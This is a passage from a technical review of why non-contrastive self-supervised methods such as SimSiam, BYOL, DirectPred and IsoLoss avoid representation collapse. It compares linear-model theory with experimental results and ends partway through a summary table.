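Scaling the usual initial weights of a ResNet-18 changed its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.10% at the normal scale, 77.69% at a tenth of it and 49.59% at a hundredth, where results also varied widely between runs. The linear model's basins predict this drop at small scales. But accuracy also fell to 46.00% at ten times the normal scale, so starting with larger weights is not a general remedy for a deep network. Even at the normal scale, the embeddings used only a small fraction of the 1,024 available directions.

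### Where linear models fall short

The models above compare embeddings by squared distance, whereas SimSiam and BYOL first scale them to length one. Bao (2023), in *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, argues that this scaling changes the prediction about weight decay. In the squared-distance model, any weight decay above $r^2/(4(1+v))$ causes collapse. But SimSiam on CIFAR-10 stayed above chance with far more weight decay than its default. Bao also reports that SimSiam and BYOL collapse immediately if trained with the plain squared distance.

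To see why scaling helps, Bao analyzed a linear SimSiam with the cosine loss, in the limit of very many dimensions. The learning term for small $p$ changes from $p^2$ to

$$\frac{p^2}{(1+v)\,\|W\|\,\|PW\|}$$

Dividing by the lengths makes learning stronger as the weights shrink. If both norms halve, this term quadruples for the same $p$. Under strong weight decay, zero may at first be the only stable point, but a nonzero one appears as the weights shrink. Bao saw this in a simulation with fifty times the default decay, where the leading direction had no nonzero stable point until about epoch 2,200.

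However, the norms in that formula combine all directions, so a few strong directions can keep them large while a weak one vanishes. Scaling therefore protects better against complete collapse than against dimensional collapse.

A more basic gap is that neither Tian and colleagues' equations nor Bao's cover every way a network can collapse. A linear encoder without biases can give different inputs the same embedding only if that embedding is zero. A real network can also use its biases to give every image the same nonzero vector, and scaling embeddings to length one doesn't prevent this. The equations explain how an encoder keeps its embeddings from shrinking to zero, which is a narrower problem than the one SimSiam faces.

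The linear encoder in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* outputs more numbers than it receives, while SimSiam reduces about 150,000 pixel values to 2,048. The usual predictor has two layers with a nonlinearity between them. Tian and colleagues offer only an intuition for that case, which is that the extra hidden units give training many random directions to start from, and some may already be close to aligned.

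## Can the predictor be computed instead of trained?

In the linear model, training pulls the predictor toward a matrix that can be computed from $F$, the correlation matrix of the predictor's inputs. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as $F$, and each of its eigenvalues $p$ is related to the corresponding eigenvalue $s$ of $F$ by the invariant parabola $s = p^2/\alpha_p$. Tian and colleagues' method, DirectPred, therefore estimates $F$ and sets the predictor to the matrix that training should reach, while the encoder still learns by gradient descent.

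### The DirectPred algorithm

For each batch of images, DirectPred does the following:

1. Compute the embeddings $f$ that enter the predictor, and average the matrices $ff^\top$ over the batch.
2. Blend the result into a running estimate, $\hat F \leftarrow \rho\hat F + (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_B[ff^\top]$.
3. Find the eigenvectors $u_j$ of $\hat F$ and their eigenvalues $s_j$.
4. Give the predictor the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues
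$$p_j = \sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon\max_k s_k$$
5. Take a gradient step on the encoder with this predictor in place, and update the EMA target.

The square root comes from the parabola, which gives $p = \sqrt{\alpha_p s}$. The factor $\alpha_p$ can be dropped because it scales all the eigenvalues equally and the cosine loss does not depend on the length of the prediction. The second term in step 4 does not come from the parabola; Tian and colleagues added this small boost to make weak directions learn faster. They also found that subtracting the mean embedding before computing $\hat F$ made the results worse, so $\hat F$ has to remain a correlation matrix.

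As an example, take a batch with four embeddings, (0.8, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.8), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). Averaging $ff^\top$ gives the matrix on the left, and DirectPred without a boost gives the predictor on the right:

$$\hat F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 0.34 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The embeddings vary strongly along the direction (1, 1), where $\hat F$ has the eigenvalue 0.64, and weakly along (1, −1), where it has 0.04. Before the boost, the predictor $P$ has the same eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the square roots, 0.8 and 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the boost adds $0.1 \times 0.64 = 0.064$ to each, giving 0.864 and 0.264. The smaller eigenvalue therefore rises from 25% to 31% of the larger one.

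In the linear model, a boost this small can determine whether a direction survives. Regardless of how $p$ is chosen, the variance along a direction grows only if $p[r-(1+v)p]$ exceeds the weight decay. With the earlier example's settings (noise variance 0.25, target ratio 1, weight decay 0.1), this requires a $p$ between 0.117 and 0.683. Without the boost, a direction with $s = 0.01$ has $p = 0.1$, so its variance shrinks. The boost raises $p$ to 0.164, which is enough for the variance to grow.

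As Tian and colleagues write, DirectPred removes the need to start the predictor outside the basin of collapse. However, the encoder can still start too small, because a small $s$ produces a small $p$.

### Accuracy with a computed predictor

On ImageNet, Tian and colleagues compared DirectPred with two trained predictors in their own version of BYOL:

| Predictor | Accuracy after 60 epochs (%) | After 300 epochs (%) |
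|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained | 64.7 | 72.5 |
| Linear, trained | 59.4 | 69.9 |
| Linear, computed by DirectPred | 64.4 | 72.4 |

The two columns also differ in optimizer and batch size, and the shorter runs used a one-sided loss. DirectPred nearly matched the two-layer predictor with a single 256-by-256 matrix that was not trained by gradient descent.

DirectPred's 2.5-point lead over the trained linear predictor is less certain. Grill and colleagues reached 71.5% with a linear predictor in 300 epochs, 1.6 points above the baseline in this table. In *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the two over 100 epochs and found no real difference, with 68.5% for DirectPred and 68.6% for the trained linear predictor. Much of the lead is therefore probably due to a weak baseline.

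On STL-10, with a ResNet-18 and 100 epochs, DirectPred reached 76.77% accuracy without a boost and 77.86% with $\epsilon = 0.1$, compared with 74.51% for a trained linear predictor. After 500 epochs, DirectPred reached 78.86% and the trained predictor 75.25%. DirectPred's accuracy rose to 80.28% when Tian and colleagues computed the predictor only on every fifth batch and trained it by gradient descent in between. They suggest that the gradient steps correct errors in the estimate of $F$. On CIFAR-10, DirectPred and the trained predictor were almost level after 500 epochs, at 89.52% and 89.33%.

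A further experiment on STL-10 tested the idea that directions with a small $p$ die out. Tian and colleagues subtracted a constant $c$ from every eigenvalue of $\hat F$ before taking the square root, and set any negative result to zero:

$$p_j = \sqrt{\max(s_j - c,\ 0)}$$

A positive $c$ zeroes the predictor in every direction whose eigenvalue is below $c$. Average accuracy fell to 65.31% with $c = 0.05$ and to 46.57% with $c = 0.1$. Accuracy varied widely between runs in both cases, with standard deviations of about 18 points. A negative $c$, which raises all the eigenvalues, did not reduce accuracy.

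The linear equations explain this. Along a direction where $p = 0$, the encoder receives no learning signal, and weight decay shrinks it. Training the predictor by gradient descent would move $p$ away from zero again, at a rate of $\alpha_p s r$. Consistent with this, when Tian and colleagues computed the predictor on every second batch and trained it on the others, accuracy with $c = 0.1$ recovered to 75.01%.

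### DirectCopy: leaving out the square root

Finding eigenvectors for every batch is expensive when embeddings are long. Wang and colleagues studied a family of predictors, DirectSet($\alpha$), in which the exponent can vary:

$$P = \frac{F^\alpha}{\|F^\alpha\|} + \epsilon I$$

Here $F^\alpha$ is $F$ with each eigenvalue raised to the power $\alpha$, and $\|F^\alpha\|$ is its largest eigenvalue. An exponent of 1/2 gives DirectPred, apart from the scaling. An exponent of 1 gives *DirectCopy*, which uses the correlation matrix as the predictor and needs no eigendecomposition. In the two-number example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, DirectCopy's predictor has eigenvalues 1.2 and 0.26.

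DirectCopy performed about as well as DirectPred on three datasets and better on STL-10:

| Dataset and training length | Linear, trained (%) | DirectPred (%) | DirectCopy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, 500 epochs | 75.25 | 78.86 | 82.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 epochs | 89.33 | 89.52 | 89.62 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 epochs | 61.42 | 62.68 | 62.23 |
| ImageNet, 100 epochs | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.8 |

The advantage on STL-10 appeared only in longer training, since the two methods were level after 100 epochs. Wang and colleagues took the other STL-10 and CIFAR-10 figures from the DirectPred paper, so some of the difference could come from the training settings. But their own comparison of exponents points the same way:

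| Exponent $\alpha$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, 300 epochs (%) | 76.82 | 77.83 | 82.01 | 80.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 300 epochs (%) | 87.82 | 88.32 | 89.17 | 88.60 |

Only the exponent 1/2 lies on the invariant parabola, yet all four exponents worked, and 1/2 was not the best. The linear model predicts a square root for a trained predictor, but the encoder evidently also learns well with other functions that give stronger directions larger eigenvalues.

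The size of the boost matters more. With DirectCopy on STL-10, accuracy after 100 epochs was 76.57% without a boost, 78.05% with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 31.10% with $\epsilon = 1$. Wang and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which the boost is a fixed addition to $p$. In the worked example, a boost above 0.117 makes every weak direction grow, but a boost above 0.683 makes every direction shrink. The failure may also come from the cosine loss, for which only the ratios between the predictor's eigenvalues matter. A large boost makes the eigenvalues nearly equal, so the predictor acts almost like the identity, and SimSiam collapses without a predictor.

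### Eigenvalues as learning rates

Because DirectPred fixes the predictor's form, the encoder's changes during training can be studied one eigenvector at a time. Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke analyzed them this way for both the squared distance and the cosine loss in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* (2022). They used a linear encoder with random, independent inputs and no weight decay, and gave the encoder and the target the same weights, as in SimSiam.

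Let $a_j$ be the component of an embedding along eigenvector $j$, averaged over views. For the squared distance, and leaving out the overall learning rate,

$$\dot a_j = p_j(1-p_j)\,a_j$$

The component grows if $p_j$ is below 1 and shrinks if $p_j$ is above 1. Since $p_j$ increases with the variance of the embeddings along that direction, training pushes every variance toward a fixed value, even though the loss has no variance term. Halvagal and colleagues call this *implicit variance regularization*.

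The factor $1-p_j$ stops growth at $p_j = 1$, and the factor $p_j$ scales the growth rate, like a separate learning rate for each direction. A component grows at a rate of 0.25 when $p_j = 0.5$, but only 0.0099 when $p_j = 0.01$. Weak directions therefore grow slowly even though they are furthest from 1.

The cosine loss works differently because scaling to length one ties the directions together. When the eigenvalues are of similar size, the size of component $j$ changes at a rate proportional to

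$$p_j\sum_{k\neq j}p_k(p_k-p_j)$$

Under the cosine loss, directions with below-average variance tend to grow while stronger ones shrink, until all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. The loss does not fix their common value. The factor $p_j$ again slows growth in the weak directions. In a network with two outputs, the eigenvalues became equal under the cosine loss at a value that depended on the starting point. Under the squared distance, both went to 1 from every starting point.

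Halvagal and colleagues' analysis of the cosine loss fails to predict the well-known collapse that occurs when the predictor is removed but the stop-gradient is kept. They derive that the embeddings avoid collapse in this setting but learning is too slow to be useful. Chen and He's SimSiam, which uses the cosine loss, collapsed completely. The mismatch may arise because the linear encoder in the analysis has no biases.

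### An isotropic loss

If the factor $p_j$ is what holds weak directions back, removing it should help. Halvagal and colleagues designed losses, which they call *IsoLoss*, that do this by rearranging the stop-gradient. The version for squared distance is

$$L_{\mathrm{iso}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|z_1 - \mathrm{sg}(z_2 + z_1 - Pz_1)\right\|^2$$

The two copies of $z_1$ cancel in the value, which leaves the ordinary prediction error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Pz_1 - z_2\|^2$. They don't cancel in the gradient, because one of them is inside the stop-gradient. In the ordinary loss, the error $Pz_1 - z_2$ travels back through the predictor, which multiplies it by $p_j$ along each direction. In IsoLoss, the error reaches the encoder unscaled, and the equation becomes

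$$\dot a_j = (1-p_j)\,a_j$$

A component with $p = 0.01$ now grows at a rate of 0.99, a hundred times faster. With a weight decay of 0.1, the change also removes the basin of collapse. The ordinary rate, $p(1-p) - 0.1$, is negative below $p = 0.113$, so weaker directions shrink to zero. The isotropic rate, $(1-p) - 0.1$, is positive from zero to 0.9, so no direction is too weak to grow. In experiments with a ResNet-18 and the cosine loss, stronger weight decay reduced the number of active directions with DirectPred, but with IsoLoss it shrank all of them without eliminating any.

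Halvagal and colleagues then trained networks with and without an EMA target, using the cosine version of IsoLoss. Each of the lower four rows averages five runs with a ResNet-18:

| Method | EMA target | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | STL-10 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, two-layer predictor | Yes | 92.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 | 38.3 |
| DirectPred | Yes | 92.0 | 66.6 | 88.8 | 40.1 |
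| DirectPred | No | 12.1 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| IsoLoss | Yes | 91.5 | 69.0 | 89.0 | 44.8 |
| IsoLoss | No | 91.5 | 64.3 | 87.4 | 40.4 |

Without an EMA target, DirectPred and DirectCopy both fell to near-chance accuracy on every dataset. IsoLoss kept working, although it lost more than four points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and brought fewer weak directions into use. So the isotropic gradient can keep training stable without an EMA target, but it doesn't provide all of the target's benefit.

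DirectPred fails without the EMA target even though its predictor is aligned with the eigenvectors of $F$ by construction, apart from a small lag in the running estimate. Loss of alignment therefore can't be the main cause of the failure, although Tian and colleagues had argued that the target helps a symmetric predictor stay aligned. Halvagal and colleagues suspect that the target mainly helps small eigenvalues grow. The success of IsoLoss, which was designed to help them grow, is consistent with this view.

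### An independent reproduction

Höppe, Miszkurka and Wilkman (2022), in *[Re] Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, rebuilt SimSiam, BYOL, DirectPred and DirectCopy for a reproducibility challenge. They report that accuracy was comparable to the original and that the predictor behaved the same way. Its matrix became nearly symmetric during training without being constrained to, and its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues aligned with those of $F$.

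The study was a course project with limited computing power. According to its code page, *Self-Supervised Learning without contrastive pairs*, all experiments used CIFAR-10, where BYOL reached 85.7% and SimSiam 79.4%. The experiments therefore test the alignment result but not the ImageNet accuracies. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, computed and trained linear predictors differed less on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10 or ImageNet. Höppe and colleagues also got SimSiam to work with a symmetric predictor by giving the predictor its own learning rate and weight decay, the kind of remedy Tian and colleagues had derived from the linear equations.

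### Other routes to the same formula

DirectPred is stronger evidence than a measurement of alignment in a trained network, where alignment could be just a side effect of training. DirectPred sets the predictor by formula, which shows that an aligned matrix with suitable eigenvalues is enough, at least with an EMA target. The choice of formula matters, since the least-squares predictor is also computed but did poorly.

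But the formula's success doesn't establish the theory that suggested it. *The Edge of Orthogonality* (Richemond, Tam and colleagues, 2023) starts from a different idea, that the best linear predictor is close to an orthogonal projection, a matrix that keeps some directions unchanged and removes the rest. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $P^2 = P$. The paper also approximates the best predictor as proportional to the correlation between the embeddings of the two views, so $P^2$ is proportional to that correlation too, which again leads to a square root.

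Two of the four predictors that Richemond and colleagues propose are fast approximations of this square root that use only matrix multiplications. A third resembles DirectCopy with a correction term. All four beat a trained linear predictor on ImageNet, and none depends on the invariant parabola. *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* (2023) presents another family of predictors, including one that replaces the square root with $\log(1+\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ measures the strength of a direction. With that predictor, accuracy on ImageNet was comparable to accuracy with SimSiam's trained predictor.

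A computed predictor may also work differently from the trained one it replaces. When Halvagal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the squared distance, DirectPred brought the eigenvalues of the embeddings' correlation matrix close to 1, as their equations predict. With BYOL's usual two-layer predictor, the eigenvalues stayed widely spread. The two predictors behaved more alike under the cosine loss, where BYOL's eigenvalues grew in steps, one after another.

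## Which other explanations of non-collapse survive testing?

The linear equations cover neither nonlinear layers nor collapse to a nonzero constant. Researchers have proposed several other explanations of why training avoids collapse, and an experiment or a short calculation can test each of them.

### Batch normalization as a hidden comparison

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each number in a network to have mean zero and variance one across the current batch, then applies a learned scale and offset. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. In Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht argued that this dependence makes BYOL an implicitly contrastive method, one that compares each image with the average of the batch. Their own copy of BYOL had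 earlier learned nothing because they had left batch normalization out of the projector and predictor.

They trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10 for ten epochs with different kinds of normalization in those two parts:

| Normalization in projector and predictor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Batch normalization in both | 57.7 |
| Batch normalization in projector only | 55.3 |
| Batch normalization in predictor only | 48.0 |
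| None | 28.3 |
| Layer normalization in both | 29.4 |
| None, with a contrastive loss | 44.1 |
| Untrained network | 28.8 |

Without batch normalization, BYOL did no better than an untrained network. Layer normalization, which normalizes each image separately, didn't help. In the run without normalization, the projector's outputs for different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. With batch normalization, the average was 0.27 for different images and 0.88 for two views of the same image.

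BYOL can collapse even with batch normalization, because its projector has another linear layer after the normalization. If that layer's weights are all zero, it outputs its bias for every image. Fetterman and Albrecht's conclusion that batch normalization makes collapse impossible is therefore too strong for BYOL, and their longer runs also weaken it. With batch normalization only in the ResNet, the network first collapsed and then gradually learned to separate the images. With no batch normalization anywhere, it learned nothing under the standard optimizer, but adding weight decay or switching to BYOL's own optimizer restored some learning.

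Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, tested on ImageNet whether BYOL needs batch statistics to avoid collapse. They confirmed that BYOL fails without batch normalization, reaching only 0.1% accuracy. With layer normalization throughout, BYOL also scored 0.1%, while the contrastive method SimCLR still reached 68.0%. But they suspected that BYOL failed because of badly scaled initial weights, which batch normalization corrects. Bad scaling hurts BYOL twice, because the same network also supplies the training targets.

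Batch normalization rescales a network's activations and makes each image's output depend on the other images in the batch. "BYOL works even without batch statistics" reports an experiment that separates these two effects. Before training, the researchers ran one batch through the network and recorded the mean and variance at each batch normalization layer. They then removed those layers and chose starting scales and offsets that had the same effect. From then on, no image's output depended on any other image. The network reached 65.7% accuracy after 1,000 epochs, compared with 74.3% for ordinary BYOL, so BYOL doesn't need batch normalization to avoid collapse.

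The remaining 8.6-point gap could still have come from a hidden comparison between images. Richemond and colleagues therefore trained another version with group normalization, which normalizes groups of numbers within one image, and weight standardization, which normalizes the weights. This version reached 73.9%. They also adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and EMA rate, but none of these changes lets the network compare images.

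SimSiam also avoided collapse when Chen and He removed batch normalization from its projector and predictor, although its accuracy fell to 34.6%. This is a weaker test because the ResNet kept its batch normalization. Batch normalization is not sufficient to prevent collapse either, since SimSiam collapsed without a stop-gradient even when it had batch normalization.

Batch normalization can prevent collapse when the loss is plain squared distance. Zhang and colleagues placed it at the end of the encoder and trained with this loss, without a predictor or stop-gradient. Training avoided collapse, though accuracy was lower than SimSiam's. They suggest that batch normalization fails under the cosine loss because scaling embeddings to length one can bring back the shared mean it removed. For example, the points (1.73, 0), (−0.58, 1.41), (−0.58, −1.41) and (−0.58, 0) have mean zero and variance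 one in each coordinate. After scaling to length one, the first coordinate has a mean of −0.19.

### A predictor that stays close to its optimum

Grill and colleagues' own hypothesis was that BYOL avoids collapse because its predictor stays nearly optimal. Under squared distance, the best possible predictor returns the average target embedding $z'$ for each online embedding $z$:

$$q^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[z' \mid z]$$

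The error that remains is the variance of $z'$ once $z$ is known. Changing the encoder also changes which predictor is best, and BYOL's update ignores this. But at the optimum, a small change in the predictor has no first-order effect on the error, so the ignored part is zero. For a fixed target, the encoder's update therefore follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z'_i \mid z)\right]$$

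Suppose two equally common photographs have target embeddings $a$ and $-a$. The target embedding's variance given the online embedding is 0 if the online network gives the photographs different embeddings and $a^2$ if it gives them the same one. Grill and colleagues hypothesized from this that collapsed states are unstable.

However, the gain from telling the photographs apart is also $a^2$, which shrinks as the target embeddings move together and reaches zero when the target collapses. Arbel and colleagues' proof that zero stays stable under an optimal linear predictor with weight decay also counts against the hypothesis.

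Two experiments that used a computed optimum gave mixed results. Grill and colleagues removed the EMA target and used regression to calculate the best linear predictor for each batch. BYOL reached 52.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary trained predictor without an EMA target. So a near-optimal predictor can prevent complete collapse even when the target copies the online network at every step.

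An optimal predictor can also hold back learning. When Tian and colleagues computed the optimum on STL-10, accuracy reached about 41%, compared with 74% to 75% for a trained linear predictor. They used a slightly regularized regression on running averages. Accuracy was similar without an EMA target, at 39.45%, and fell to about 35% when they inserted the solution only every second, third or fifth batch. These networks had learned little, since an untrained ResNet-18 scored 28.8% on the same dataset in Fetterman and Albrecht's runs.

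The two results are compatible if an optimal predictor protects the information in the embeddings but does little to make the encoder add more. The linear model behaves this way, since its encoder barely changes when the predictor learns much faster. The best results without an EMA target came from a predictor that learned about ten times faster than the rest of the network but still lagged behind the optimum.

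### The vector that all images share

Zhang and colleagues analyzed the kind of collapse that the linear equations leave out, in which all embeddings become the same nonzero vector. They split each embedding $Z$, scaled to length one, into two parts:

$$Z = o + r$$

The *center* $o$ is the average embedding of the batch, and the *residual* $r$ is what distinguishes an image from that average. In complete collapse, the center has length one and every residual is zero. (The split can't detect dimensional collapse, because embeddings that vary along a single line can still have an average of zero.)

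One conjecture was that a gradient pointing toward the center makes the center grow, and a gradient pointing along an image's own residual makes the residual grow. Training with only one of the two parts in the loss confirmed both effects.

In SimSiam, the loss pulls the prediction $P_a$ for one view toward the embedding $Z_b$ of the other. That pull can be written as

$$Z_b = P_b + (Z_b - P_b)$$

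The first term, $P_b$, is the pull that would remain with a predictor on both branches, and that arrangement collapses. Whatever protects SimSiam must therefore be in the extra term, $Z_b - P_b$. Zhang and colleagues split this term into its own center and residual and removed each in turn, on CIFAR-100:

| Part of the extra term kept | Accuracy (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Center and residual | 66.62 | No collapse |
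| Center only | 48.08 | No collapse |
| Residual only | 66.15 | No collapse |
| Neither | 1 | Collapse |

Either part is enough to prevent collapse, and the residual alone preserves almost all the accuracy. These runs changed the gradient directly, so they are better evidence than a pattern observed during ordinary training.

The extra term's center pushes predictions away from their average. In measurements, it contained about −0.5 times the average prediction. In Mirror SimSiam, the reversed arrangement that scored 1%, the coefficient is about +0.2, so the gradient strengthens the shared vector.

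The simplest predictor, which only adds a learned vector $b$ to each embedding, makes this push explicit. Let $m$ be the cosine similarity between prediction and target, divided by the length of the prediction. When $b$ stops changing, it equals, on average,

$$b = \frac{1-m}{m}\,o$$

and the pull on the embedding is proportional to

$$Z_b - (1-m)\,o$$

If $m = 0.75$, the predictor stores a third of the center and the update subtracts a quarter of it. In the trained network, $b$ and the center had a cosine similarity of 0.99, close to the predicted value of 1. At exact collapse, though, the push is parallel to the embedding, so it can only change the embedding's length. Length doesn't affect the cosine loss, so the push can't restart learning.

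For the residual, Zhang and colleagues propose that training reduces correlations between the numbers in an embedding. A one-layer predictor has to learn these correlations, as eigenspace alignment also suggests. Training then makes the prediction resemble the unaltered target, which pushes the predictor toward the identity and reduces the correlations. In SimSiam training, correlations did fall after the first few epochs.

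In a further test, SimSiam was trained for five epochs and then for one epoch with a collapsing loss, which shrank the residuals nearly to zero. Training with a loss that only penalized correlations quickly restored them. Reducing correlations can therefore undo a near-collapse, but the test used an explicit penalty, so it doesn't show that SimSiam's residual gradient works the same way.

Contrastive losses also push embeddings away from the center. SimCLR's gradient subtracts a weighted average of the batch's embeddings, which includes the center. Zhang and colleagues tested a toy version with one randomly chosen negative image, which reached 36.21% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 47.41% when they kept only the center of the negative embedding, and the network collapsed when they removed the center. Fetterman and Albrecht may therefore have been right that comparing images with an average prevents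 collapse. But they wrongly assumed that only batch normalization could supply the average, since SimSiam's predictor can learn it.

### Projections and differences in rank

Two other accounts concern what the predictor does to the directions in which embeddings vary. In *The Edge of Orthogonality*, Richemond and colleagues start from a standard fact about linear regression. Take a batch of online embeddings $Z$ and target embeddings $Z'$, with one row per image. The best linear predictor produces the predictions

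$$ZP^* = \Pi_Z Z', \qquad \Pi_Z = Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top$$

where $\Pi_Z$ is an orthogonal projection. It keeps the part of the target that the online embeddings can reproduce and removes the rest. On this view, BYOL reconstructs a cleaned-up version of its own embeddings, and the stop-gradient and EMA target help keep their directions at right angles and equally strong. If the two branches come to agree completely by the end of training, the best predictor becomes the identity, which keeps every direction.

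But this last step assumes that the embeddings still vary in every direction. If both branches output the same constant vector, a predictor that keeps only that vector's direction also has zero error. The argument therefore describes how successful training ends, but not why training gets there. The better evidence for this account is that the computed predictors derived from it work.

Zhuo and colleagues' rank differential mechanism, the theory behind the predictor that uses $\log(1+\sigma)$, explains why training should raise the effective rank of the embeddings. The predictor weakens directions that are already weak, so its outputs have a lower effective rank than the target embeddings that the online branch is trained to match.

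In the earlier DirectPred example, without the boost, the embeddings have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.2 along their two directions, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. DirectPred scales these directions by the same factors, 0.8 and 0.2, so the predictions have standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.04 and an effective rank of only 1.25. To match the target, the online branch has to strengthen the weak direction relative to the strong one.

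This account correctly predicts several failures. With the identity as the predictor, there is no difference in rank, so SimSiam collapses. Mirror SimSiam trains the embeddings to match the lower-rank predictions, and it collapses too. The account also covers methods without a predictor that treat the two branches differently in some other way.

But a difference in rank isn't enough by itself to prevent collapse. DirectPred's formula produces this difference whenever the directions have unequal strengths, yet DirectPred's accuracy fell to near chance without an EMA target. Complete collapse also removes the difference, because constant outputs have an effective rank of 1 on both branches. The mechanism can therefore spread embeddings across more directions only if they already vary.

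### A proof for a nonlinear network

Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, studied a small nonlinear two-layer network on data with one strong feature and one weak feature. Without a predictor, all neurons tend to learn the strong feature and ignore the weak one, which leads to dimensional collapse.

The predictor starts as the identity matrix, and training changes only its off-diagonal entries, which mix the outputs of different neurons. Wen and Li describe two effects:

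- **Substitution:** One neuron learns the strong feature first. The predictor can then use that neuron's output in its prediction for a second neuron, so the second neuron doesn't have to learn the strong feature itself.
- **Acceleration:** The borrowed feature speeds up the second neuron's learning of the weak feature, so training doesn't ignore it.

This analysis follows a nonlinear network from its initial weights to the end of training, which the linear theories can't do. But the data are artificial and the outputs are normalized, so it mainly explains how a predictor prevents dimensional collapse.

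Wen and Li's proof also requires the predictor to learn *more slowly* than the encoder, so that the first neuron can establish the strong feature. Grill and colleagues needed it to learn faster than the encoder to replace the EMA target in a deep network. Both can be true in their own settings, but the disagreement means that neither speed is a general requirement for avoiding collapse.

### Is scaling to length one necessary?

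Bao's case for feature normalization rests partly on the report that BYOL and SimSiam collapse immediately under plain squared distance. Grill and colleagues had found otherwise for BYOL on ImageNet:

| Normalization in the loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaling to length one | 72.5 |
| Layer normalization | 72.5 |
| None | 67.4 |
| Batch normalization | 65.3 |

Without normalization, the projector's outputs grew rapidly for about 100 epochs and leveled off at a length of around three million. The linear equations don't predict this growth, but the outputs did not shrink to zero. Halvagal and colleagues also trained BYOL successfully with squared distance.

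Scaling to length one is therefore unnecessary in at least some settings. Bao's narrower prediction, that this scaling protects against strong weight decay, is still plausible. Grill and colleagues used a weight decay of only $10^{-6}$, so their runs did not test that prediction.

### Does curvature push a network out of collapse?

In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) attributes non-collapse to the nonlinearity of the projection head, the small network between the encoder and the loss. Chaudhry argues that a smooth, curved head makes collapse a saddle point, from which the loss slopes down in some direction. Training would then tend to leave a collapsed state even without a penalty for constant outputs.

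A version with one number shows the mechanism. For a head $h$, an embedding $z$ and a fixed target $t$, the curvature of the squared error is

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(h(z)-t)^2 = h'(z)^2 + (h(z)-t)\,h''(z)$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be if the head is curved and an error remains. Suppose the head has a slope of zero at $z$, a second derivative of 1 and an error of −1. The gradient is then zero and the curvature is $0 - 1 = -1$, so $z$ is a local maximum of the loss, and after a small disturbance training can move away from it in either direction. Chaudhry proves that in many dimensions, a smooth nonlinear head usually creates at least one direction of negative curvature if an error remains. A linear head creates none because its second derivative is zero.

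The argument depends on the error signal persisting at collapse, but the error is zero at exact collapse, where every view has the embedding $c$, the target is also $c$ and the predictor maps $c$ to itself. Only the nonnegative term then remains. Chaudhry acknowledges that "perfect collapse" implies a zero gradient under squared error, but assumes that differences between predictor and target maintain an error during training.

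The paper gives three reasons for this assumption, and all of them fail at exact collapse:

- The EMA target lags behind the online network. But the two can become identical, and averaging then leaves them unchanged.
- The predictor almost never equals the identity. But it only has to return the right output for the single input $c$.
- Random alterations make the target partly unpredictable. But a constant encoder gives every altered view the same embedding, so nothing unpredictable remains.

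Chaudhry also assumes that the head adapts faster than the encoder. This conflicts with the first assumption, because a fast head would quickly remove any constant error. The head also doesn't always adapt faster. Heads with the smooth Swish activation made relative updates 90.3 times as large as the encoder's without batch normalization, but only 0.9 times as large with it.

The experiments support a weaker claim about networks near collapse. Chaudhry trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss like SimSiam's, after shrinking the head's initial weights to a tenth of their usual size. This reduced the variation in the embeddings about a hundredfold but did not make them constant. Networks with Swish heads began to recover, and the variation first increased just as negative curvature appeared. Networks with ReLU heads, which are piecewise linear, stayed near collapse when trained with small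 steps and no batch normalization.

But BYOL and SimSiam normally use ReLU, so this mechanism can't be their usual protection against collapse. Chaudhry attributes the success of ReLU heads to large training steps and batch normalization. Even linear heads eventually recovered in some runs, so a network can escape a near-collapsed state without curvature.

### Which accounts fit together?

The question remains open. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues write in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) that the reason these designs prevent collapse "is not fully understood". Chaudhry makes a similar point about existing theories of projection heads.

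Many of the accounts are compatible because they describe the same process in different terms. The linear equations, the rank account and the residual part of Zhang and colleagues' decomposition all involve a predictor that treats strong and weak directions differently while the target keeps both. The center part of the decomposition also helps prevent all embeddings from becoming the same nonzero vector. None of the mechanisms that survive testing moves a network out of *exact* collapse, so they all need the embeddings to vary somewhat when training starts.

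| Account | Compatible with the linear equations? | Reaches nonlinear networks? | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization compares images | Not needed by them | Yes, through experiments | Refuted as a requirement |
| Near-optimal predictor | Yes | Yes, for a fixed target | Can prevent complete collapse, but an exact optimum can limit learning |
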